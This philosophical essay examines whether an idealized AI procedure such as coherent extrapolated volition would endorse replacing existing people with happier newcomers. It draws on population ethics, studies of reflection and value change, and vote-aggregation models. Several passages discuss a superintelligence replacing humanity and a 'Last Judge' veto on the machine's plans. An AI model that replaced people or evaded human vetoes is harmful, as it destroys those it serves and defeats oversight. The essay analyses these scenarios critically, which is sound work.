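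If Alice has been born by the last step, returning to a world without her means killing her, which the rule forbids, so the trader cannot complete the cycle of trades. The trick could still work on someone who is only revising plans before Alice's birth, because dropping her from a plan kills nobody. The rule therefore protects living people consistently, but it is not a complete theory of which people to create.

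Concern for people who exist now also permits humanity to come to an end. If people stopped having children and built artificial successors instead, only the successors would be left within about a century, and nobody would have been killed. Shiller recommends this gradual route, and someone attached to the human species would need a further principle to rule it out.

We could try to strengthen the rule by treating every shortfall in a person's life as a harm and minimizing the total. Greaves explains that this would give us a reason to avoid creating a person with a very good life merely because it could have been better. If a child will have a well-being of 90 but could have had 100, her existence adds a harm of 10, whereas having no child adds none. The rule avoids this result if it limits what we may do to people and does not count each imperfect life as a harm.

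### Whether adding people is neutral

The ban on killing does not determine how much good the newcomers would add, and many people think they would add none. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, describes the intuition that adding people has no value unless it benefits those already living. If this intuition is correct, the newcomers' happy lives would not count as a gain that could offset the loss of existing people, and premise 4 would fail.

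The philosopher John Broome found a serious problem with the idea that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Suppose we can add a person with a well-being of 5 or add the same person with a well-being of 100. If the idea is right, both resulting worlds are as good as the original, and so as good as each other. But the world in which she has 100 is clearly better.

We could say instead that the larger world is neither better nor worse than the original, nor exactly as good, as may be true of two very different careers. This removes the contradiction, but Broome objects that it makes neutrality *greedy*, meaning that neutrality can cancel out harms to people who already exist.

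The replacement case illustrates the objection. One measure of the harm of dying now, which Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, sets out, is the difference between how good a person's whole life will be if she lives on and how good it will be if she dies. Let Ann's life be worth 50 if she lives on and 30 if she dies tonight, and consider three futures:

- *K*: Ann lives on with 50, and Ben never exists.
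- *K+*: Ann lives on with 50, and Ben exists with 5.
- *R*: Ann dies tonight with 30, and Ben exists with 100.

*K+* adds Ben without affecting Ann, so by neutrality *K* is not better than *K+*. *R* and *K+* contain the same two people, and *R* has the higher total (130 against 55), so *R* is better than *K+*. If *K* were better than *R*, it would also be better than *K+*, which neutrality rules out. So *K* is not better than *R*, and replacing Ann with Ben does not make the world worse.

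A matching argument, using a future in which Ann lives on and Ben has 200, shows that *R* is not better than *K* either. So if neutrality is right, replacement makes the world neither better, as the replacement argument concludes, nor worse, as the objection to it claims. Someone could resist this result, as Velleman might, by denying that Ben's gain of 95 outweighs Ann's loss of 20.

According to *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, Harvard University's report of one of his talks, Broome thought greedy neutrality could overwhelm our assessments of any policy that changes the population. He suggested that this is probably a reason to reject the intuition of neutrality. Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) that the intuition can be defended if we interpret it correctly.

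In "Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry" (2020), Johann Frick avoids Broome's comparison of worlds by starting from what we have reason to do. He compares creating people to making promises. We have a reason to keep any promise we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Likewise, we have a reason to see that anyone who exists has a good life, but no reason to create people just so that they can have good lives. If we are going to create Ben, we should prefer that he have 100 rather than 5, but his possible happiness gives us no reason to create him.

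On Frick's account, Ann has a claim that Ben lacks. She exists, so the reason to make her life go well already applies. The reason to make Ben's life go well is conditional on his existing, so we can respect it by not creating him. The account is also consistent over time, because someone who knows that Ben will have claims once he exists cannot approve, on day one, a plan to violate them. It therefore explains why a rule might protect people from birth.

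Frick's comparison with promises raises a problem, because it may be better not to make a promise that we will keep imperfectly. Every human life goes badly in some ways, so Frick has to explain why having no children isn't the safest course. Focusing on reasons for action instead of the value of worlds may also fail to avoid the wider difficulties. Greaves notes that philosophers have proved *impossibility theorems*, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of several very plausible conditions, and that similar theorems hold for what we ought to choose.

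If reasons of well-being are conditional, they also give us no reason to keep humanity going by having children. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) considers another reason, that humanity has final value and that sustaining it is the appropriate response. This value belongs to humanity, so a new generation could presumably preserve it after everyone now alive has died.

### Values that refer to "me" and "now"

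Self-interest has a problem much like Ann and Ben's. Wei Dai, who proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), discusses it in the post *Where do selfish values come from?* and its comments. Someone is about to copy an egoist. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist hopes this copy will choose the 2 units, since both copies will be future selves. But the copy, also an egoist, will take the 1 unit. The egoist therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

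Wei Dai describes three designs for a selfish agent. One cares only about its own perceptions. Another starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who has not made it. Both would want to change themselves if they could. The third is stable because its goals contain a detailed description of one individual from the start, but humans are not born with such a description of themselves.

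People who noticed this conflict in themselves could *freeze* their present values, replacing "me" with a fixed description of a certain person. They could also *rewind* their values, treating the way those values narrowed as a mistake and undoing it. Someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. Wei Dai also considers keeping the conflict, perhaps because people value a way of deciding that is not too alien to them. He does not choose between these responses.

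Attachment to existing people can also be frozen or rewound. Freezing it produces the closed list. Rewinding it to a point before anyone knew who exists would remove all special concern for Ann over Ben, which is probably the best argument from inconsistency for premise 3. But consistency does not require rewinding, because the closed list and the rule that protects people from birth are consistent too. The rule would even survive rewinding, since someone who had no idea who existed could still want nobody to be killed to make room for a better person.

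Wei Dai returned to the problem in 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. The theory assumes that agents have no *indexical* values, which refer to things like "me" or "now". Dai thinks such values are not reflectively consistent but that humans seem to have them. He lists what to do about this as one of several problems in decision theory, and he considers most of them wide open.

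One commenter on the earlier post replied that caring about a particular individual can be stable. An agent that can point to the individual does not need a full description of them, just as a computer can find a file by its location. Wei Dai answered that he was trying to explain how people come to care more about themselves than about others. Another commenter wondered whether selfishness is a value, or whether people implicitly and falsely assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If selfishness rests on that false assumption, full information would correct it, and people might give their own wish to go on living less priority over the same wish in others.

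Ruth's love for Tom passes the test the egoist fails. Suppose someone copies Ruth, and one copy can either give Tom 1 unit or let the other copy give him 2. Both copies want him to have the 2, because their concern is for Tom, not for the copy who is choosing. Ruth also doesn't want to stop herself from loving a child she might have later, although that child would compete with Tom for her time. She seems to have a stable policy of loving whichever children she has, which is the family equivalent of a policy of protecting people once they are born.

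### Existing people in a very large universe

In his 2008 post *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Yudkowsky favors existing people for a reason based on physics. He thinks we probably live in a *Big World*, a universe large enough that every plausible person exists somewhere. If space is infinite, for example, an exact duplicate of you should exist within about 10^(10^29) meters, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies more duplicates.

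In a Big World, declining to create someone here does not deprive them of existence, because they will be born elsewhere. Yudkowsky therefore cares less about adding people and more about how well people's lives go. He rejects "routinely killing off citizens to replace them with happier babies" because those babies would have existed anyway, and the policy would only cause more of them to be born into places where lives are short. He thinks that once someone has been born here, we are responsible for their future and cannot "hand them back by killing them". He admits that he is confused about this kind of reasoning and not sure that his argument makes sense.

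The argument is weaker against the replacement case than against routine killing. The agent replaces everyone only once, and the newcomers may live very long, so only the people now alive have their lives cut short. The newcomers also exist elsewhere, but so do the people they replace. If a newcomer's existence in a distant region weakens our reason to create her here, Tom's survival in another region might equally weaken our reason to save him.

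Yudkowsky could reply that proportions matter. He wants as large a share as possible of his future selves to be happy, and killing Tom here reduces the share of Toms who live long and happy lives. But creating a newcomer here, with an excellent life, increases the share of her lives that go well. By this measure she has a claim too, and it could be stronger than Tom's if her life here would be much better than her lives elsewhere.

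A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Carl argued that concern for proportions could lead a superintelligence to neglect present people. It could run simulations that continue the lives of people from anywhere in the universe. Rare minds have fewer copies, so it would need fewer simulations to improve the average for one of them. We are probably fairly common, since we find ourselves existing, so the superintelligence would help rarer minds first. Yudkowsky answered that this argument assumes a mind never stops having experiences. He later said he did not want to rest his case on such details, and that in a large universe he cares more about better lives and less about creating more people.

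Even if the Big World argument works, it depends on cosmology. In the comments, Yudkowsky considers a small world, where people who are never created here never exist at all. He thinks it would then be good to create enormous numbers of people whose lives were only modestly happy, and that this seems repugnant only because we cannot grasp such large numbers. Another commenter warned that an AI with this morality would quickly replace all humans with beings with a greater capacity for well-being. An idealized person who relied only on the Big World argument would have to give up their special concern for existing people if they learned that the universe was small. Frick's reason for protecting people who already exist would apply in a universe of any size.

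## How learning and reflection change partial concern in practice

Nobody can run an ideal extrapolation to see what would happen to Ruth's love for Tom. Some people, though, have already learned things that an idealization might teach everyone, or have thought about a moral question for longer than most, and researchers have compared them with other people. These comparisons can at best suggest which way reflection tends to shift people's values, because an ethics class, or even years in a monastery, falls far short of CEV's conditions.

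### Parfit on what a person is

People might learn that they are wrong about what a person is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit defended *reductionism* about personal identity. On this view, a person's existence consists of a body, a brain and a series of connected thoughts and experiences, and no further fact, such as having the same soul, makes a man of sixty the same person as a boy of six.

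In his best-known argument, Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of Tom's brain into a new body, and that both patients wake up with Tom's memories and character. The patients are two different people, so they cannot both be Tom, and neither has a better claim to be him. But if only one transplant had succeeded, we would say that Tom had survived. Two successful transplants can hardly be as bad as death, so Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character.

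Parfit thought that accepting that the boundaries between lives are less deep than we assume should change how people feel. He wrote that his own death came to seem less bad to him and that other people seemed closer. He also thought this view helped answer a common objection to utilitarianism, that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a burden on another. If the view is right, burdening one person to benefit another is more like accepting a burden today for a benefit next year.

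This somewhat weakens Nebel's argument that Tom's death deprives him of something nobody else's happiness could restore. If Tom at sixty will be only loosely connected to Tom now, dying young may be less bad for the present Tom than we assume. But the newcomers would have no psychological continuity with Tom. They would not remember his childhood or carry out his plans. Reductionism might console Ruth if someone replaced Tom with a perfect psychological copy, but it gives her no reason to accept a better stranger in his place.

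Parfit thought reductionists could defend either keeping a special concern for their own futures or giving it up. Whether people would in fact lose this concern is a psychological question.

### Monks who deny the self

Buddhist philosophers reached a similar view long before Parfit, and teach that it removes the fear of death. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this claim by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans.

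Researchers first asked 520 people, including 60 monastics, how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, and whether some core self stays the same throughout life. Nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, then rated their fear of death, and several of the questions were about the destruction of the self.

Finally, 1,181 Americans, Hindus and monastics imagined having six months to live. They could take a single dose of medicine and gain another six months, or let a stranger with the same disease have it. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain rising from a month or less to more than five years.

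| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Kept the medicine every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | – |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |

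The monastics denied that the self exists more firmly than the other participants did, and 95% of them said this belief helped them cope with death. But they feared the destruction of the self most and were the least willing to give up the medicine. Most would have kept it to live six more months, even if it could have given a stranger more than five years.

Nichols and colleagues rule out disbelief in an afterlife as the reason for the monastics' fear, because the monastics believed in one as much as the other groups did. They also consider that the monastics may have answered more honestly, or thought that a monk's life would do more good than a random stranger's. But they favor the explanation that the monastics accept the doctrine and still feel like lasting selves whenever they remember the past or imagine the future. Tibetan Buddhists distinguish a philosophical belief in the self,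 which argument can remove, from an innate one that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

The study compares groups at a single point in time, so it cannot show that learning the doctrine made anyone more afraid. But it counts against the prediction that accepting reductionism would be enough to make people lose their self-concern. An idealization that gave Ruth true beliefs about personal identity might leave her wish to live and her love as strong as before.

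However, besides correcting the monastics' beliefs, CEV would make them more like the people they wish they were. The researchers also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, and their average for fear of self-annihilation was only 2.23. If the monastics share this ideal, CEV would reduce their fear. Like Judith, the mother who hopes to outgrow her favoritism, they may hope to outgrow their concern for themselves. They could lose that concern and still not want anyone to replace the people they love.

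### Coherence as a route to impartiality

People might also become impartial by making their own goals consistent. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes an argument of this kind about machines. He thinks programmers could not fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even a machine that makes paperclips would have to work out whether staples count. It would do so by looking for coherence among its goals, beliefs and plans, and Petersen argues that this would widen its concern in four steps:

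1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who, like the man in Parfit's example, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic, but knows she will cancel it when the day comes. To carry out her plan, she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital.
2. Software can be copied easily, so a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant with the same goals. Bostrom calls such a chain of agents a *teleological thread*.
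3. The thread also runs backward. The machine's designers are its predecessors, so their intentions help to determine what its goal is.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's. The machine would therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical in this way. One obstacle is Sidgwick's point that the distinction between one individual and another seems fundamental. I benefit later from a sacrifice for my future self, but not from one for a stranger. Petersen replies that copying software would blur this distinction, though he concedes the distinction is harder to deny for humans, who have separate bodies.

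The fourth step is also weak. A machine has a reason to cooperate with its descendants because they will pursue its goals, but strangers may have opposite goals. Two people's goals can differ even without a sharp line between them. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who coherently seeks to maximize suffering.

Ruth's goals, unlike Hortense's, are already coherent. She expects to want Tom to live tomorrow and next year, so she has no conflict with her future selves to resolve. Even if coherence led her to consider everyone's goals impartially, she would still care which people survive, because those goals would include other people's wishes to live and to keep those they love.

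Someone could also use the idea of a teleological thread to defend replacement. Bostrom suggests that an advanced program might care more about preserving its goals than itself. A person who felt the same way might welcome newcomers who pursued human goals more successfully. But Bostrom notes that humans usually have survival as a final goal, and a newcomer who took Tom's place could not achieve Ruth's goal of keeping him alive.

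### Wider concern and weaker attachment

People often describe moral progress as a widening of concern, from family to nation to humanity and perhaps to animals. People can come to care about more beings in this way and still favor particular ones.

Suppose Ruth gives Tom's interests a weight of 10, a stranger's 1 and a hen's 0. If she learns about factory farming and raises the hen's weight to 0.5, she still favors Tom over strangers by ten to one. If she then raises a stranger's weight to 5, the ratio falls to two to one, but she cares about Tom as much as before. Even if she gave everyone now alive a weight of 10, she could still object to replacing any of them with someone new.

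Widening concern could still help the case for replacement if it reached people who do not exist yet. In the notation of the replacement argument, the gain from replacement, *V*(*R*) − *V*(*K*), would increase while the weight of the attachment, *a*, stayed the same, and a large enough gain could outweigh the attachment. But widening could also weaken the case if someone who used to care only about friends came to care about every living person for their own sake.

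The best experiment on moral teaching measured whether it widens moral concern. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group (UC Riverside, 2020).

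The researchers also checked what students bought on campus. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat's share of purchases fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat ethics, with no sign of a rebound during the two months of data. In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a video with factory-farm footage. The researchers again found that students ate less meat after the instruction.

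So even brief teaching can change moral opinions and some behavior. But the researchers chose meat partly because students' opinions about it are unstable, and their love for their families is probably more stable. A student can also give up chicken without caring less about her brother. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that extrapolated values would include more concern for animals, but it provides little evidence about whether they would keep special concern for existing people.

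Professional philosophers have reflected for much longer. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* describes a survey in which almost 60% of ethics professors thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other fields. The groups differed less in what they ate. Studying ethics may have changed the ethicists' minds, or people with this view may be more likely to become ethicists.

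Long study has not made most philosophers consequentialists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only about three in ten academic philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view. Many of the others would permit or require people to favor their own friends and children. This is some evidence that thinking about ethics for a long time doesn't make everyone impartial, though it doesn't show what philosophers would believe with full information.

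*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures impartiality more directly. One part of the scale measures *impartial beneficence*, or how much someone values maximizing overall welfare regardless of who receives it. The other measures *instrumental harm*, or how willing someone is to accept harm as a means to greater welfare.

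Supporting killing people to replace them requires both impartial beneficence and a willingness to kill for the greater good. Someone who gave most of her income to distant strangers might score high on the first but refuse to kill anyone. She would reject sudden replacement, though she might accept Shiller's gradual version. A person may also score high because of what she thinks morality requires rather than what she feels, as Judith would. The scale could help estimate how many people resemble Judith, but we can't learn from a single score whether more reflection would make someone more like her.

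### Population judgments after a prompt to reflect

Premise 4 of the replacement argument requires that the newcomers' lives add value. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked whether people think creating happy people makes the world better. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, then rated the effect of adding one person from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no difference. The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one.

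Most participants did not share the intuition, discussed by Broome, that adding happy people is neutral. In another experiment, participants thought an extra happy person improved an empty world (5.64) more than a world of ten billion (4.74). But how strongly people favor adding happy people seems to depend on the question. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports that 183 Americans, asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, gave an average answer of 4.45, close to the midpoint.

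Two of the experiments by Caviola and colleagues also tested the effect of reflection by telling some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think "long and hard". In the first experiment, 213 people compared a civilization of 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with larger but less happy ones. They answered on a scale from 1, which favored the small civilization with its higher average happiness, to 7, which favored the larger one with its higher total.

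| Larger civilization | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at level 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at level 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at level 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 billion people at level 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection moved people toward favoring greater total happiness, but they still tended to prefer 1,000 extremely happy people to a billion moderately happy ones. In the second experiment, 237 people judged whether to add 1,000 less happy people to 1,000 extremely happy ones. The average rating rose from 3.33 to 3.91 with reflection, which was still slightly against adding them.

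Some of this shift may come from better arithmetic. Comparing totals requires multiplication, while averages can be compared by reading two numbers, and in an earlier experiment fewer than half of the participants recognized that two civilizations had the same total happiness. Participants who noticed the larger total may have learned a fact without changing their values, like Fred when he learns which box holds the diamond.

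These experiments could not measure attachment to existing people, because participants chose which of two imaginary civilizations would come into existence, and nobody had to die to make room for the better one. The researchers also point out that someone can consider one world better than another without thinking it right to bring it about. The results therefore support the claim that reflection could increase *V*(*R*), the value people place on a future with many happy newcomers, but not that it would reduce *a*.

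### What extinction judgments reveal about existing people

Most participants in the extinction experiment ranked no catastrophe as best, the death of 80% of people as second and the death of everyone as worst. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. It classified those who chose the latter as finding extinction *uniquely bad*, because going from 80% to 100% adds fewer deaths but removes humanity's future.

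Only 23% of this group in the British sample found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that most people focused on the victims. The share rose to 47% when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and to 50% when the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences. It reached 77% when survival would lead to a very long future without war, crime or sadness. An American sample showed a similar pattern, with 19% in the basic version and 67% in the utopian one, but the effect of sterilization was not statistically significant.

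People who scored higher on a test of resisting their first answer were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. People who had made reducing the risk of extinction their main cause were also more likely to hold this view, and 24 out of 28 of them did in the basic version of the study. These are only correlations, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that careful thought makes people give more weight to the long-term future.

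That is another case of widening. Someone who thinks about the future may come to see extinction as a greater loss without thinking that the deaths of present people matter any less. In the utopian version, humanity reaches the same wonderful future whether there is no catastrophe or one that kills 80% of people, but 87% of participants still ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last. This is some evidence that the deaths still mattered to them. However, the deaths didn't make the future any better, so participants didn't have to decide whether a better future could justify them.

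Expert surveys have addressed a different part of the replacement case, which is whether newcomers could exist at all. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will create one by 2100. Many experts expected these minds' combined capacity for welfare to grow quickly, perhaps matching that of billions of humans within a decade of the first one. The experts disagreed about whether the minds' welfare would be positive overall. The survey may also have attracted people who already took digital minds seriously.

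Those are forecasts about which beings will exist, and someone could accept all of them and still oppose replacement. To test premise 3 directly, researchers could ask people to choose between keeping everyone now alive and replacing them with beings who would live better. They could then present the best arguments on both sides, give people time to think, and ask again. They would also need to ask which answer people wanted to count, since someone might change her mind and still regret having been persuaded.

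## From many individual attachments to one collective verdict

Suppose Ruth's love for Tom survives reflection, and so do everyone else's attachments. Billions of idealized people would then each be devoted to a different handful of others. CEV acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and very few people have any particular wish about Tom. Everyone's attachments could therefore survive reflection and still have no effect on what the machine does.

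### Whether attachments to different people cancel

Yudkowsky thinks that love combines better than hatred. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone.

Ruth loves Tom and wants him to live, and a man in Lagos wants his sister to live. These wishes fit neither pattern, because they conflict only if there is too little room for both people, and they don't reinforce each other. Ruth and the man could still agree on a policy, such as letting everyone keep the people they love. Only a few people feel strongly about whether to keep Tom, but almost everyone feels strongly about whether to adopt the policy.

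### An example with 150 ties each

Suppose there are 8 billion people, each attached to 150 others, and each attachment has a strength of 1. Everyone also has a weak preference, of strength *b*, for replacing any given person they are not attached to with something that realizes value better.

Consider a proposal to replace Tom alone. If 150 people are attached to him, they contribute 150 units of opposition, and the other 8 billion contribute *b* units of support each. Leaving aside Tom's own wish to live, the attachments win if

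150 > 8,000,000,000 · *b*

An attachment must therefore be more than 53 million times as strong as one of the weak preferences. This is less demanding than it sounds, because Ruth has a weak preference about almost everyone on Earth. If the agent replaced everybody, she would lose her 150 people and gain 8 billion small improvements, so by the same inequality she would object if the people she loves matter more to her, taken together, than a better population everywhere else. Many people would probably say their loved ones do matter more, though reflection might make them take the 8 billion improvements more seriously.

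Let *b* be one 80-millionth of a unit, so that the weak preferences about any one person add up to 100 units. The attachments to Tom then outweigh the weak preferences by 150 to 100. But in a majority vote about Tom, 8 billion people would vote to replace him and about 150 would vote to keep him. If the machine held such a vote about each person, it would replace everyone, although every voter would rather keep everyone, because each would lose 150 units and gain only 100.

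Counting the strength of preferences avoids this result, and so does letting people trade votes, as they could in Bostrom's parliament. Muehlhauser and Williamson applied that scheme to one person's possible selves, and Arbital applies it to humanity, giving each person a delegate who can use limited influence on the decisions that matter most to that person. A few committed vegans could then protect animals from a majority with little to gain from hurting them. Ruth's delegate could likewise concentrate on Tom and support other people's families in return.

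The average person has 150 people attached to them, but the number varies. The last column of this table shows how strong a person's own wish to live must be to save them.

| Person | Attachments against replacement | Weak preferences for it | Own wish to live needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, whom 150 people love | 150 | 100 | None |
| A recent immigrant with 60 friends and relatives | 60 | 100 | More than 40 |
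| A recluse whom nobody loves | 0 | 100 | More than 100 |

The recluse's wish to live would have to be stronger than a hundred attachments. Strangers could also save him if each of the 8 billion cared even slightly, with strength *c*, that he go on living for his own sake. Almost the same people would then contribute to both sides, so he is safe whenever *c* is larger than *b*, however small both are. Nebel's argument from a person's own good supports *c*, and Velleman's refusal to rank persons would reduce *b* to zero. For someone nobody loves, these views about strangers could matter more than people's feelings about their own families.

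### Coherence and influence

Yudkowsky's rules for combining wishes are closer to the sum in this example than to a vote. He defines *coherence* as strong agreement between many extrapolated people, without strong disagreement from others. It increases with how many people agree, how strongly they feel and how settled their philosophy is. Active opposition reduces it, but less if the opponents contradict themselves. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity could therefore counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

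*Influence* is what the machine does in response to coherent wishes. Yudkowsky requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and he requires the most agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures. Suppose the machine would replace someone only if support were ten times as strong as opposition. The recluse's wish to live would then have to be stronger than only 10 units, instead of 100, to keep him safe.

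This rule is better at stopping a killing than at keeping people alive indefinitely. Few possible futures keep all 8 billion people alive that way, and reaching one would mean changing how the world works. Yudkowsky's example of a background rule is aging and death, which he calls the opposite of what he would prefer, but under his own standard, abolishing them would take broad agreement.

He demoted these rules later in the same essay. He had realized that he was confusing a pleasant world to live in with a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants. Rules that require compromise are hard to remove, because people have to compromise about removing them, and he now wanted a strong enough consensus to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He reclassified the rules as optional features of a "Nice Place to Live", which might appear in the starting procedure only if they did not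 get in the way of better rules. So humanity might choose to give the recluse the extra protection, but the starting procedure doesn't guarantee it.

### Self-interest and the missing guarantee

Yudkowsky expects people to survive mainly because CEV takes their wish to live into account. He also considers the case where 80% of humanity are "bastards" whose extrapolated wishes are selfish. He argues that even they would not vote to send themselves to hell, "ordinary selfishness being enough to prevent that".

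The same reasoning works well against replacing everyone at once, since every voter would die. Each person's wish to live would count against the proposal, in addition to everyone's attachments. But self-interest protects people only from plans that would also harm the voters. Yudkowsky accepts that the 80% might exclude everyone else from the procedure, or let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. Self-interest also gives no protection if reflection leads a majority to lose their wish to live.

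Yudkowsky refuses to write guarantees into the starting procedure, even a simple remedy like a ban on replacement. When a correspondent objected that some rights should not depend on a majority, he answered that the machine could learn which rights are inalienable only by asking people. He argued that programmers who wrote in a right that most extrapolated people did not recognize would be taking over the world. He guesses that humanity will add a bill of rights to whatever replaces the starting procedure, but if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would expect to get at least three wrong.

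Instead, he suggests that a *Last Judge* might look at the predicted outcome before the machine acts. The judge could answer only yes or no, and the programmers could stop the project but not adjust the result. He would allow about three attempts, since anyone who kept trying new procedures could choose the outcome they liked. Arbital describes a stricter version, in which the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing about the outcome except that the judge rejected it.

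The judge's task would be difficult if, as Yudkowsky expects, even a good future contains something horrifying. He imagines the judge seeing bereft parents whose infants the machine has allowed to become something other than human, along with wise philosophical justifications for allowing it. The judge would easily notice if people were replaced suddenly, since nobody the judge knew would be there, but might see nothing wrong if people died peacefully over a century and artificial successors took their place.

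The judge would also have present-day attachments, so the Last Judge protects existing people partly by giving one unidealized person a veto. Suppose everyone's idealized self had endorsed replacement and the judge said no out of love for a daughter. Someone who thinks reflection improves our values would call this a mistake, while someone who distrusts the extrapolation would say this is what the judge is for.

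### Why only people now living have a vote

In all these schemes, the voters are people who already exist. Suppose we also gave votes to 8 trillion possible newcomers, each with a preference for being created no stronger than *b*. They would contribute 100,000 units, far more than the 150 people who love Tom. The choice of whose values to extrapolate could therefore decide the outcome before anyone reflected.

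One reason to start with living people is that they can add others later. Yudkowsky would let extrapolated humanity decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Arbital warns that including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent, since their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. They might, for example, want to rule as god-emperors over other animals that suffer. Intelligent aliens could have equally strange wishes. The dead are a harder case because their values would be much like ours, but the living could still choose to include someone like the physicist Leo Szilard.

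A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the living are the obvious choice. A rich person might want votes to reflect present influence, and a woman with many children might want to count future generations. Giving everyone an equal vote would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating the values of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds. We would object to extrapolating only the values of men, or only those of the head of an AI company, because the people left out might suffer if those included did not care enough about them. Moret thinks the same objection applies more strongly to extrapolating only human values, given how humans treat animals in factory farms. Animals or digital minds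 could suffer on an astronomical scale if a future civilization neglected them.

Moret would add future beings to the base only once they existed. Moret rejects having the machine satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, because the machine could then create huge numbers of minds with simple wishes, whose preferences would outweigh everyone else's. Under this rule, the present members decide which beings to create, knowing that the newcomers will have votes afterwards.

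This prevents newcomers from voting themselves into existence, but it doesn't permanently protect the people already here. Each generation could approve a somewhat larger next generation until the original 8 billion were a tiny minority and few voters had any attachment to them. Moret relies on the extrapolated voters to foresee such dangers. They might also protect themselves with a rule against killing, if later voters could not repeal it.

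Moret also answers an objection by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks CEV would itself replace humanity. Yampolskiy thinks present people would find the values of a vastly improved humanity unacceptable, so the machine would have to replace or rewire them. Moret replies that the improvements happen only in models of people's minds, and the people themselves need not change. If they did want enhancement, it could be gradual and leave their memories, basic desires and relationships largely intact.

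That reply answers the claim that extrapolating people's values automatically replaces the people themselves. But extrapolation might still result in a recommendation to replace them. Moret considers this implausible and writes that nobody seriously defends killing all sentient beings and creating new ones. Shiller, however, defends replacing humanity without killing anyone, and someone who accepts the four premises of the replacement argument would expect better-informed people to agree.

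Even Moret is unsure whether anyone should try the wider proposal in practice. A programming error might lead the machine to create enormous numbers of digital minds without recognizing their suffering, and people who wanted a human-only base might react in ways that leave animals worse off.

### Whether partial people would agree

In the example of the 150 ties, everyone had values of the same form, but real people might disagree much more after reflection. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith examines the idea that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong values to the extreme, the result would be nearly worthless. AI safety researchers usually worry about this with machines, and Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't also apply to other people. For example, classical utilitarians agree about many ordinary cases with negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering. But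 at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

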